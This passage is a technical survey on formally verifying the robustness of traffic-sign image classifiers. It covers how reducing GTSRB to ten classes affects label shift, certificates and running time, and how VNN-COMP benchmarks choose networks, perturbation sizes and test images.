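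Dropping classes doesn't reliably remove label shift either. Keeping the same classes in both sets preserves the ratio between any two of them within each set, so any shift among them remains. The shift can even grow. For example, three classes might make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the training set and 30, 50 and 20 per cent of the test set. Dropping the rarest class leaves 62.5 and 37.5 per cent in the training set and the reverse in the test set, so the gap for each remaining class widens from 20 percentage points to 25.

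Dropping the rarer classes removes every error on them, whatever caused it. This alone can raise the reported accuracy. If a 43-class network classified 95 per cent of the images in the ten most frequent classes correctly and 85 per cent of the others, its accuracy on the full test set would be 90.1 per cent. Testing the same network only on the frequent classes would give 95 per cent.

### How much label shift there was

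Stallkamp and colleagues designed the official split to keep the class proportions the same in every part, so any label shift should be small, and the class counts confirm this.

A standard measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p_train(y) − p_test(y)| over all classes. It is 0 if the two sets have identical proportions and 1 if they have no class in common. The same formula can measure class imbalance, by comparing the training proportions with a dataset in which every class is equally large. The official label counts of both datasets give these values:

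| | Training against test proportions (label shift) | Training against equal proportions (imbalance) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all 10 digits | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| GTSRB, all 43 classes | 0.021 | 0.337 |
| GTSRB, 10 most frequent classes | 0.006 | 0.054 |

The label shift in the full dataset is 0.021, which is larger than in MNIST but still tiny. The class whose share differs most is the speed limit of 80, which makes up 4.74 per cent of the training images and 4.99 per cent of the test images. Much of the shift comes from rounding, because a track can't be split between the two sets. The rarest classes have nine physical signs each, and three quarters of nine is 6.75, so seven went into training and two into testing.

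The total variation distance also limits how much the label shift can change a network's accuracy. Accuracy is the sum of p(y)·r(y), where r(y) is the share of images in class y classified correctly. If the r(y) stay fixed while the class proportions change, accuracy can change by at most the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest r(y). The label shift in GTSRB could therefore change accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, even if the network got every image right in some classes and none in others. If it got at least 70 per cent right in every class, the limit would be about 0.6 points.

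Keeping only the ten most frequent classes makes the training set much more balanced. The largest of the 43 original classes has almost 11 times as many images as the smallest, while among the ten the ratio is 1.5. The distance from equal proportions falls from 0.337 to 0.054. The smallest class also has seven times as much data, with 1,470 training images of 49 physical signs instead of 210 images of seven.

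If restricting the classes made the network more accurate, the likely causes are that the remaining classes are larger and more even in size, and that there are fewer labels to confuse. For example, the restriction removed the speed limits of 20, 60, 100 and 120, which are easy to mistake for the limits that remain. Wu and colleagues do not report the same network's accuracy with 43 outputs, so the size of any gain is unknown.

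Classifiers can reach high accuracy on GTSRB without restricting it to the most frequent classes. The best linear classifier in the original competition used hand-designed image features and reached 95.68 per cent on all 43 classes, compared with the VeriX network's 93.83 per cent on ten. The VeriX network was probably limited mainly by having only 20 ReLUs to separate the signs. Other networks in this line of work are even less accurate. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports 84.8 per cent on GTSRB for a network trained for ten passes over the training data.

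Two extra training runs would show where a gain in accuracy came from. The first would train the same design with 43 outputs and score it only on the 6,480 test images of the ten frequent classes. If it does nearly as well there as the ten-class network, restricting the classes mainly improved the reported figure by leaving out the harder images. The second would train the ten-class network on only seven tracks per class, the number available for the rarest signs. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the gain came from having more training data per class. With networks this small, both runs need little compute compared with verification.

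### Two readings of the explanation

Taken literally, Wu and colleagues' explanation means that the training and test sets of GTSRB follow different distributions and that using fewer classes prevents the resulting errors. The class proportions in the two sets give this little support. The explanation is easier to defend if it refers to the appearance of rare signs. Seven training signs and two test signs are too few to represent all the 20 km/h speed limit signs in Germany well. Even after a fair random split, both test signs may look unlike anything in the training set, for instance because one is in deep shadow and a branch half hides the other. The effect on the network is then much like that of a distribution shift within the class, and dropping the class removes it. But the cause is too little data, and a larger sample from the same roads would fix it.

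On a looser reading, "not as identically distributed" means that the classes differ in size. GTSRB is far less balanced than MNIST, and a small network trained on it may well neglect rare signs. Choosing classes by frequency is a sensible response to that problem, but if the problem were a difference between training and test data, it would be more natural to choose classes by how much they differ between the two sets. The next sentence of the appendix, where the stated benefit is "an appropriate model with high accuracy", also supports this reading. Wu and colleagues probably meant class imbalance and used the wrong term.

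The phrase could also refer to the dependence between images of the same sign, since statisticians often pair "identically distributed" with "independent". Selecting classes does not reduce this dependence, because the kept images also come in tracks of 30.

The wording matters because readers who copy the method may believe that a shorter class list protects against distribution shift. They may then skip checks that would detect a real shift, such as testing the network on signs photographed elsewhere.

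### German networks on Belgian and Chinese signs

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) includes a traffic-sign benchmark by Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara. Its networks were trained on all 43 classes of German signs and then tested on road signs from Belgium and China.

The Belgian dataset has 62 classes, 23 of which match a German class, and the Chinese dataset has 58, 15 of which match. *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) gave the matching classes their German labels and deleted all the others, because accuracy would otherwise have been "very low". This left 1,818 Belgian and 1,590 Chinese test images.

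Part of this procedure resembles the VeriX cut, since it also filters a test set by a list of classes. Here, though, there is good reason to expect that the signs look different. These are the results for the two networks that the researchers tested on all three countries' signs:

| Input size | German signs (43 classes) | Belgian signs (23 classes) | Chinese signs (15 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
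| 64 × 64 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

The 64 × 64 network misclassifies 3.6 per cent of German signs, 11.8 per cent of Belgian signs (about 215 images) and 18.5 per cent of Chinese signs (about 294 images). All of these images belong to classes that the network had learned, so matching the labels did not remove the shift. A likely reason is that signs with the same meaning can differ in design. For example, Chinese warning signs are yellow with a black border, while German ones are white with a red border.

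The drops of 8 and 15 points combine the effect of appearance with that of class mix, because the three columns average over different classes. The shared classes may include some that the network often misclassifies even in Germany, or the foreign datasets may contain more images of those classes. The networks also keep all 43 outputs, so they can still predict a class that the filtered test set doesn't contain. A cleaner comparison would score the network on the German test images of the same 23 classes, weighting each class by its share of the Belgian images, and do the same for the 15 Chinese classes. Label shift could explain the whole drop only if this reweighted German accuracy fell to 88.17 and 81.50 per cent, which seems unlikely for a network that classifies more than 96 per cent of German signs correctly.

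The ranking of the two networks also changes between countries. The 48 × 48 network is slightly worse on German and Belgian signs but better on Chinese signs by 2.4 points, or about 38 images. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks for Enhanced Traffic Sign* (2023) notes that this network has the best average over the three datasets.

### Other reasons to leave classes out

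Many experiments use only some of the available classes, and most of the reasons are unrelated to distribution shift. The most common practical reason is that the network or solver has limited capacity. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), which computed formally guaranteed explanations for networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. Each network only had to tell two MNIST digits apart. MNIST is nearly balanced, so the restriction can't have been meant to balance the classes, but a two-class task suits a network of that size.

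Another reason to restrict the classes is to save effort. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* presents a method that uses additional networks to express properties that are hard to write as formulas over pixels. Its GTSRB experiments cover only "the first ten (of the 43) classes" to avoid repeating similar experiments too often. A partial set was enough because the experiments were meant to show that the method works, not to measure its absolute performance.

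These classes differ from the ten in VeriX. If "first" refers to the official numbering, the set consists of eight speed limits, the sign that ends the limit of 80, and "no passing". It shares only five classes with the ten most frequent. It is also much less balanced, because the speed limit of 20 has only 210 training images. Nearly all its signs are round and differ mainly in their digits. Results on the two sets are therefore not comparable, although both are ten-class versions of GTSRB.

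Sometimes the method itself requires clearly distinct classes. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) studies classifiers that first recognise a sign's colour, shape, symbol and text and then infer its class from these four attributes. Some pairs of German signs differ in only one attribute, such as the 30 and 50 speed limits, which differ only in their text. Misreading that attribute can turn one class into the other, so the guaranteed tolerance for such errors is zero. The researchers therefore selected certain classes and merged them into broader groups, one of which contains eight speed limits. They made the resulting dataset, GTSRB-Sub, deliberately easier so that a nonzero tolerance is possible.

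GTSRB-Sub also has new training, validation and test sets of 22,079, 2,759 and 2,761 images, roughly an 80/10/10 split. The test set is one image larger than 92 complete tracks, which suggests that the researchers split the data by image. Views of the same physical sign therefore probably appear in more than one set.

To test novelty detection, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and checked whether a monitor flagged inputs from the remaining classes, which therefore had to stay in the test set. VeriX, by contrast, removes the other 33 classes from both training and testing, so the network's accuracy doesn't measure how it handles signs from those classes, such as stop signs. The network has only ten outputs, so it would have to give a stop sign one of the ten labels.

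### The ten classes in later work

The ten-class version has been used beyond the experiment for which Wu and colleagues made it. In their work on faster explanations, De Palma and colleagues use "a 10-class version of GTSRB" from previous work, most likely VeriX. They say they chose their datasets because these are popular in research on formal explanations. Comparability is a better argument for using the ten classes than distribution shift is. It would be unfair to credit a new method with a speed-up if it has to rule out only nine rival labels and the old one had to rule out 42, so a direct comparison with VeriX requires the same classes.

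The full set remains practical for work that doesn't need this comparison. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in February 2026, uses a network with 43 outputs taken from recent studies of explanations. It has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a hidden layer of 128 units. On 32 × 32 images this comes to about 24,700 ReLUs, more than a thousand times as many as in the VeriX network that reached 93.83 per cent.

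Researchers who use a reduced set should list the official class numbers, because "ten-class GTSRB" could mean either the ten most frequent classes (1, 2, 4, 5, 9, 10, 12, 13, 25 and 38) or classes 0 to 9. A reader who guessed wrong would train on a set in which half the classes were different.

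## What a smaller class set changes in the result

If a proof rules out all 42 rival labels for a network on GTSRB, it also rules out the nine that remain for the same network in the ten-class version. This doesn't hold if a separate network is trained for the ten classes, because a proof about one network implies nothing about the other.

### One network, fewer rivals

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) defines a network's margin over a rival class as the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the rival. The worst-case margin is the smallest value of this margin over the box of allowed images. The network is locally robust exactly when its worst-case margin over every rival is positive.

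Suppose a 43-class network correctly labels three photographs of 50 km/h signs. These are invented worst-case margins for each photograph:

| Rival class | Photo A | Photo B | Photo C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 (kept) | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Speed limit 80 (kept) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Smallest of the other 7 kept rivals | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Speed limit 60 (dropped) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Smallest of the other 32 dropped rivals | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
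| **Against the 9 kept rivals** | verified | verified | violated |
| **Against all 42 rivals** | verified | violated | violated |

Photo B can be certified only if the 60 limit is left out of the comparison. A photograph that passes against all 42 rival classes also passes against any nine of them. A counterexample found with ten classes is still a counterexample with all 43, because an altered image that gives the 30 limit a higher logit than the 50 limit does so whether or not the network also has an output for stop signs. So if a researcher takes a trained 43-class network and ignores 33 of its outputs, the share of images from the ten kept classes that are both correct and robust can rise but can't fall.

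How much a smaller class set raises the result depends on which classes are dropped. For several networks, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) computed how large a perturbation could be while provably not causing the network to choose a particular wrong class. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.066 (in straight-line distance) when that class was the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. It was 0.075 for a random class and 0.079 for the least likely one. Dropping a class that is never the runner-up therefore changes little. On GTSRB, the dropped speed limits are probably the runners-up for many images of the four remaining speed limits, so dropping them is likely to affect results more for speed limits than for yield signs.

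A small class set can also be deliberately hard. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) reduces MNIST to the digits 3 and 8 because they look alike. Each image then has only one incorrect class to rule out, but that class is often close to the correct one.

### Two networks trained separately

The argument about margins doesn't apply to the VeriX network, because Wu and colleagues trained it on the ten classes alone and its weights differ from those of any 43-class network.

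A robustness certificate for a network trained on one class set may not hold for a network trained on a larger or smaller set. Suppose a network's label depends on a single number, and that training images of the 30, 50, 60 and 80 speed-limit signs lie near 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A network with all four classes might have boundaries around the 50 class at 0.35 and 0.55, so an image at 0.5 is robust to any change smaller than 0.05. In a network trained without the 60 class, the upper boundary could be at 0.7. If the lower boundary is at 0.3, the same image is robust to any change smaller than 0.2, so a certificate for the three-class network doesn't show that the four-class network is robust. But the lower boundary could also be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. If it is at 0.47, the image is robust only to changes smaller than 0.03, and at an ε of 0.04 the four-class network is robust where the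 three-class network isn't.

Which images are robust often differs between networks, even when the networks have the same class set. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) estimated the critical ε of individual images for 12 MNIST networks. An image's critical ε is the largest perturbation size at which its label provably stays correct. They then ranked the same test images by critical ε for each network and compared the rankings in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.39, and for one pair it was 0.13.

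On average, networks with fewer classes seem to be more robust. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Adding classes usually also adds training data or leaves less of it per class, which could explain the difference. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained nine classifiers with different numbers of classes, then did so again with the total number of training images held constant. Robustness fell as classes were added in both cases. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives theoretical support, deriving a bound under which small perturbations become more likely to cause an error as the number of classes grows, assuming all classes are equally common.

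Both experiments used attacks rather than proofs, and neither used traffic signs. They make it likely that a ten-class GTSRB network will have a higher verified accuracy than a 43-class network of the same design, but they can't be used to convert one figure into the other.

### The effect on running time

Since VeriX checks each pixel against the other labels, a rough model of its running time is the number of pixels, times the number of rivals, times the average time for one check. For the small convolutional network on GTSRB, this gives

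1,024 × 9 × 1.574 s ≈ 14,500 s,

which is 12 per cent above the measured 12,935 seconds. With 42 rivals the product is about 4.7 times as large. If the measured time grew by the same factor, one explanation would take almost 17 hours instead of 3.6, and 100 signs would take 70 days.

This estimate comes from a model that fits loosely. Its predictions are 24 and 29 per cent too high for the two dense GTSRB networks and 31 to 43 per cent too low for the three MNIST networks. For the small network that estimates an aircraft's position, it predicts 29 seconds, but Wu and colleagues measured 115. That network has no rival labels, so some of the time evidently has nothing to do with them.

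The factor of 4.7 also assumes that the verifier checks the competing classes one at a time, and that ruling out a dropped class takes as long on average as ruling out a kept one. Many of the 33 dropped signs look nothing like the image in question, so simple bounds may rule them out quickly. The verifier can also stop at the first counterexample, so pixels that end up in the explanation may need only a few checks. Both points suggest a factor below 4.7. But 20 ReLUs might separate 43 classes so poorly that each check becomes harder. Wu and colleagues report only ten-output networks for GTSRB, so they give no measurement of the actual factor.

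Other verifiers don't have to treat rivals separately. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds a final layer that subtracts every logit from the logit of the original label, and the verifier must prove that none of the results is negative. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets up the problem in much the same way, with one difference per rival. A tool that computes bounds layer by layer can bound the hidden layers once and reuse the result for all 42 differences, so the computation should grow much more slowly than the number of classes. Extra rivals can still make a proof fail, since the hardest of 42 rivals is at least as hard to rule out as the hardest of nine.

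Bosman, Berger and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on the full GTSRB dataset, allowing an hour per query. Their two convolutional networks, trained in the ordinary way, reached 92.7 and 94.7 per cent test accuracy. They searched for the critical ε of each of 100 test images. For about 85 per cent of the correctly classified images, at least one query near the critical value ran out of time or memory. This left an average gap of three to four brightness steps between the largest ε with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample. The share of images affected was nearly as high for two ordinary convolutional MNIST networks, at 76 and 78 per cent, but was 25 per cent for a six-layer fully connected GTSRB network. Network design seems to matter at least as much as the number of classes.

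### Signs from the missing classes

A ten-class network with no "stop" class might label a stop sign "yield". If the score for "yield" is far enough above the other scores, a sound verifier will correctly prove that the network gives this wrong label to every image in the box being checked.

The VeriX network's reported accuracy of 93.83 per cent excludes test images from the dropped classes. The network would misclassify all 6,150 of these images, so its accuracy on the full test set would be 48.1 per cent.

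Frequency is also a poor guide to which signs matter. Stop, no entry and children crossing are among the 33 dropped classes, while the two no-passing signs are among the ten kept. Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, point out that misreading a 130 km/h limit as a stop sign is far worse than misreading it as a 120 km/h limit. They distinguish one-to-any verification, which checks whether an image's label can change to any other, from one-to-one verification, which checks whether it can change to one particular label. One-to-one verification would suit a safety question such as whether a small perturbation can make the network misread "stop" as "priority road". It checks only one alternative label, so it may be feasible where a full proof isn't, but the network needs outputs for both signs.

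### Robustness differs between classes

Dropping classes removes test images as well as possible wrong labels, and images of some classes take larger perturbations to misclassify than others. Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured this on three MNIST networks with 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. For every correctly classified image, they searched for the critical ε in steps of 0.002, using a complete verifier with a one-hour limit per query. Within each network, the critical values differed significantly between most pairs of digits. MNIST has nearly the same number of images of each digit, so unequal amounts of training data can't be the main cause.

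One network could also be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit, so the choice of classes can decide which network looks better. Suppose network A is provably robust on 90 per cent of the images in the frequent classes and 60 per cent of the rest, and network B on 80 and 75 per cent. If the two groups are the same size, B has the higher rate on the full dataset (77.5 per cent against 75), but A has the higher rate on the frequent classes alone (90 per cent against 80).

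In a second experiment, Bosman, Münz and colleagues used images of the digit 9 and examined each possible wrong label separately. The critical values again differed significantly between most labels, which fits the earlier point that some wrong labels matter much more than others.

Training for robustness can widen the gap between classes. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) describe how adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images, makes distinctive classes more robust but disadvantages classes that are hard to recognise. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) calls a class "vulnerable" if its robustness is below the overall figure. Leaving vulnerable classes out of the average raises it, even if the network is unchanged.

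Nobody seems to have published verified results for each class of GTSRB. Bosman, Münz and colleagues announced such experiments, but the 2025 article pools the classes and uses 100 test images, only about two per class. So it isn't known whether the ten most frequent signs are more robust than the other 33. The ten have more training data, which should help, but four of them are speed limits that differ only in their digits.

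### Alternatives to dropping classes

A paper that makes a claim about traffic sign recognition should keep all 43 classes and report a result for each one. Bosman, Münz and colleagues suggest reporting "robust recall", the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits a certified robustness score into one profile per class and measures how unequal the profiles are. Per-class results are weakened by small samples. The test set shows only two physical signs of each of the rarest classes, so a robust recall of 50 per cent might mean that the network handles one sign well and the other badly. The paper should therefore print the number of signs next to each percentage.

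A researcher worried that a network neglects rare signs can reweight the training data instead of deleting classes. Each image of the 20 km/h limit, one of the rarest signs, would then count almost 11 times as much as an image of the 50 km/h limit. Resampling does much the same by drawing the rare images more often. Neither method supplies new signs, and a network that repeatedly sees the same seven 20 km/h signs may memorise them. The verifier must also still rule out 42 other classes, so reweighting doesn't help if the classes were cut to save computing time.

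Merging similar signs into groups reduces the number of labels without removing any images. For a given network, a proof that the predicted sign stays the same also proves that its group stays the same. A proof only for the group is weaker, because it still allows the network to misread a 50 limit as a 30. Merging suits a system that responds the same way to every sign in a group, such as one that slows down for any warning sign. It makes little sense for speed limits if the car has to obey the number.

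*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) tested a form of merging on CIFAR-10. It picks one target class, keeps some of the others separate and merges the rest into a class called OTHER. An attack counts as a success only if it moves an image into or out of the target class, so the task is the same for every network, regardless of its number of labels. Over 20 random orderings of the classes, going from ten labels to six made little difference, but networks with four or two labels were much more robust. If GTSRB behaves similarly, a modest amount of merging may not improve robustness much.

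An eleventh output, "other sign", would let a ten-class network reject signs outside its ten classes. It would be trained on the images of the 33 remaining classes, and all 12,630 test images would stay in use. By the estimate for VeriX, one more rival class to check would add only about 11 per cent to the running time. The new class would contain 19,589 very different training images, half of the total, so the network may choose it too often. The researcher also has to decide whether a perturbation that turns "yield" into "other sign" violates the property. It probably does if the car ignores rejected signs, but perhaps not if the car passes them to a second system, and a reject option is only worth adding if there is such a system.

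For a paper about a verifier, reporting results for both class sets is usually best. The ten-class results allow a comparison with VeriX and the work that followed it, and the 43-class results give some idea of how the method performs with more rivals. If the full 43-class run takes too much compute, running it on a smaller sample of images is better than omitting it. A third run, which needs little compute, could check the 43-class network against only the nine kept rivals. Comparing this run with the full check on the same images isolates the effect of ignoring rivals, and comparing it with the ten-class network isolates the effect of retraining.

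### Details needed to reproduce a reduced set

Even a small slip can leave a class set in doubt. Bosman, Berger and colleagues write that GTSRB has 42 classes, one fewer than the official files contain, and a reader would have to look at their published networks to learn whether a class is missing. A paper that uses a reduced or merged set should state:

- the official number of every class it keeps, the new label of each, and the rule that selected them
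- whether it removed the other classes from the training set, the test set or both, and how many images and physical signs remain in each
- whether it used the official split or a new one, and how a new one keeps tracks together
- the scaling, cropping and colour treatment of the images
- whether it trained a new network or ignored some outputs of a larger one
- which test images it gave to the verifier, with the number from each class and the treatment of misclassified ones
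- which rival labels the verifier had to rule out for each image

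## Choosing networks, perturbation sizes and test images

After choosing the classes, a researcher must choose the network, the size of ε and the images to give the verifier. VNN-COMP is a useful source of examples because anyone who proposes a benchmark there must record these choices in files that others can download and rerun. Its CORA benchmark contains networks of one design, trained in three ways on each of three datasets, including MNIST, and its traffic-sign benchmark uses all 43 classes of GTSRB.

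### How VNN-COMP packages a test

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), reports on a competition with eight teams and 20 benchmarks. By 2026 the competition had grown to 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances. Companies, university groups and tool developers propose benchmarks, and the entrants vote on them. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the entrants go into the regular track, and the others go into an extended track with its own ranking.

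Each instance needs a network file in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and a property file in a text format called VNN-LIB. For local robustness, the VNN-LIB file gives a lower and an upper limit for every input value and lists the other labels, which the network must not choose. An MNIST image needs 1,568 limits and nine other labels, while a 64 × 64 colour image of a road sign needs 24,576 limits and 42 other labels. The file gives the limits but not ε, so readers have to calculate ε from them and can easily miss a mistake in the scale.

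The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, has a formal grammar and can also express properties of several networks at once. Every regular benchmark now comes in the new version.

Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the time limit for each instance, and these limits should add up to no more than six hours. That is enough for 45 instances of eight minutes each or 216 of 100 seconds, so longer limits mean fewer images.

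### The network and its training

A network's activation function affects which verifiers can take part, and ReLU is the safest choice. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks, where enough splitting leaves only linear problems. A sigmoid curves smoothly from 0 to 1 and has no straight pieces, so splitting its input range improves the approximation without making it exact. Some tools can't read sigmoid networks at all; NeVer2, a 2024 entrant, supported only feed-forward networks with ReLU layers. Results on networks with less widely supported layers therefore partly reflect which tools can load them.

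Training can matter as much as design. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to label the training images correctly, but not to tighten the bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP), a common form of certified training, also uses the bounds. For each training image, it computes an interval for every logit over the whole box, using the interval arithmetic from the two-input example at the start. It then takes the worst combination these intervals allow, with the correct class's logit at the bottom of its interval and every other logit at the top of its own. Training adjusts the weights so that even this combination gives the correct label.

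For example, suppose a first-layer unit has weights 3 and −3, and its value before the ReLU is 0.4 at the original image. With an ε of 0.1, this value can move by 0.6 either way, so the unit is undecided. If training shrinks the weights to 1 and −1 and adjusts the bias so that the value at the original image is still 0.4, the value can move by only 0.2. The unit then stays active throughout the box, and the verifier doesn't have to split its ReLU. Smaller weights also keep the intervals narrow in later layers, so simple bounds are more often enough for a proof.

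Certified training reduces ordinary accuracy, since a network often needs large weights to pick up fine differences. Konstantin Kaulen contributed a benchmark of networks trained this way to the 2026 competition. In it, a convolutional design called CNN-7 classifies 83.54 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly after training for an ε of 2/255, but only 57.19 per cent after training for 8/255.

### One design, three kinds of training

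The CORA benchmark comes from the team at the Technical University of Munich that develops the verifier of the same name. Its networks have seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs each, or 1,750 in all. The MNIST version has about 575,000 parameters. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 versions have about 1.1 million each, because they take 32 × 32 colour images. For each dataset, the team trained one network in the ordinary way, one with IBP, and one with set-based training, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once and trains it to keep the set of outputs small. This gives nine networks and 180 instances. The team set a limit of 30 seconds per instance to encourage fast verification.

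In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 152 of the 180 instances, 25 with proofs and 127 with counterexamples. (Vibecheck is a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant.) Ladner and colleagues list the answers by instance number, without naming the dataset or the training method, so they don't support an exact breakdown. But the numbers fall into clear blocks:

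| Instances | Proved by at least one tool | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 59 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| 60 to 119 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 120 to 179 | 6 | 48 | 6 |

The first block is probably MNIST. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, took about 1.25 seconds to find each counterexample in that block and about 2.75 seconds in the other two, which would make sense if the first block contained the smaller networks.

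Within the first block, the results follow a repeating pattern of three. All 20 of the instances numbered 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 59 ended in proofs. Instances 1, 4, 7 and so on went unsolved 19 times out of 20, and instances 0, 3, 6 and so on gave counterexamples 18 times out of 20. The benchmark has 60 property files for 180 instances, so each group of three most likely tests one image on three networks with different training. If so, a network's training almost completely determined whether the same digits led to a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. The numbering alone doesn't show which training each network had, though the one with the counterexamples may have had ordinary training and the one with the proofs certified training.

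Very few of the benchmark's instances were moderately hard, although the overall score of 152 out of 180 makes it look as if many were. In the middle block, for example, α,β-CROWN took at most 0.3 seconds to find each counterexample. Because a total hides these differences, anyone who builds a test from networks trained in different ways should report results for each network separately.

### What an epsilon means in brightness steps

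Multiplying an ε on the 0 to 1 scale by 255 converts it to the brightness steps of an ordinary image file. The experiments described so far look quite different after the conversion:

| Experiment | Data | ε on the 0 to 1 scale | Brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| VeriX with DeepPoly | GTSRB | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | MNIST, GTSRB | 0.01 | 2.6 |
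| König | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 3.1 |
| VeriX, complete checks | MNIST, GTSRB | 0.03 | 7.7 |
| VeriX with DeepPoly | MNIST | 0.05 | 12.8 |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST | 0.25 | 63.8 |

The smallest perturbation size is about a quarter of the step between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file. The box of allowed inputs therefore contains no image that such a file could store except the original. A proof at this size can still help to compare verifiers.

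Many networks also standardise their inputs, which changes the scale again. MNIST networks often subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. An ε of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale then becomes about 0.32 in the units the network receives. Using 0.1 in the standardised units by mistake tests less than a third of the intended perturbation, which inflates the verified accuracy.

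The box can also include values darker than black or brighter than white. Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, so a box that lets every pixel get darker or brighter includes negative values, and a counterexample with negative values isn't a valid image. The box is usually cut off at 0 and 1 to prevent this. That makes the box smaller and the proof easier, so a paper should state whether its boxes are cut off.

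### Why one epsilon can spoil a test

If ε is very small, simple bounds prove every instance and all verifiers get the same score. If it is very large, an attack finds a counterexample almost at once. The range in between can be narrow and differs from image to image.

The test images also limit how large an ε any network can be robust to. Suppose two images with different labels differ by at most d in any pixel value. The image halfway between them is within d/2 of both. The network can give this halfway image only one label, so at least one of the two originals isn't robust at an ε of d/2. On MNIST, d is usually close to 1, because somewhere one digit has a white stroke where the other has black background, so the limit is close to 0.5. GTSRB, however, contains dark photographs with little contrast. If every value in two such photographs with different labels lies between 0 and 0.2, at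 most one of them can be robust at an ε of 0.1. An ε copied from an MNIST paper may therefore be too large for any network to be robust on every GTSRB image.

When networks are compared at a single ε, the choice of ε can also determine which one looks better. Suppose network A's label stays the same under changes of up to two brightness steps on each of five images, while network B's stays the same up to one step on two of the images and up to five steps on the other three. At an ε of 1.5 steps, A is robust on all five images and B on three. At an ε of three steps, B is robust on three and A on none.

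Bosman, Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each image's critical ε. The values for all the test images form the network's robustness distribution, which gives the share of robust images at any ε. The search is simple in principle, because a proof at one ε also holds for every smaller one, and a counterexample at one ε also works for every larger one. The verifier can therefore keep halving the remaining range, and eight queries are enough to narrow 255 steps down to one.

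The queries closest to the critical value are the hardest, because the margin there is close to zero. With a limit of one hour per query, eight queries for each of 100 images can take up to 800 hours, or 33 days. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that complete verification required a lot of computation on some of their CIFAR and GTSRB networks. On the two ordinary convolutional GTSRB networks, timeouts left an average gap of three to four brightness steps, which is as wide as the entire ε in König's study.

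A pilot that takes less computation is usually enough for choosing ε. For a few dozen images, an incomplete verifier can find the largest ε it can prove, and an attack program can find the smallest ε at which it produces an adversarial example. Between these two values neither program settles the question, so a complete verifier is needed. Two or three sizes that fall in this gap for many of the pilot images make a good test. The final test should use other images, so that the difficulty isn't tuned to the images that produce the score.

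The box can limit inputs other than pixel values. Another MNIST benchmark in VNN-COMP, proposed by the team that develops the verifier Marabou, puts a generative network in front of the classifier. This network turns a digit and a short code into a slanted version of the digit. The box limits the code, so a proof covers a range of slants instead of independent changes to 784 pixels. Six tools settled all 72 instances in 2026, 64 of them with proofs. How well such a proof applies to real slanted handwriting depends on how well the generative network imitates it.

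### The traffic-sign benchmark

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan built their traffic-sign benchmark from binarised networks, in which almost every weight is +1 or −1. These networks are meant to save memory and energy in a car's computer. The largest of the three has about 1.8 million parameters, which take up about 7 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each but about 0.2 megabytes at one bit each. Values passed between layers can also be +1 or −1. Multiplying such a value by a weight gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so a unit can find the sum by counting agreements. With 100 inputs and 60 agreements, the sum is 60 − 40 = 20.

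Eraşcu and Postovan trained each network for 30 passes over the training data:

| Input size | Input values | Accuracy on GTSRB | Weights of +1 or −1 | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 96.45% | 1,772,896 | 2,368 |
| 48 × 48 | 6,912 | 95.28% | 904,288 | 832 |
| 30 × 30 | 2,700 | 81.54% | 1,005,584 | 0 |

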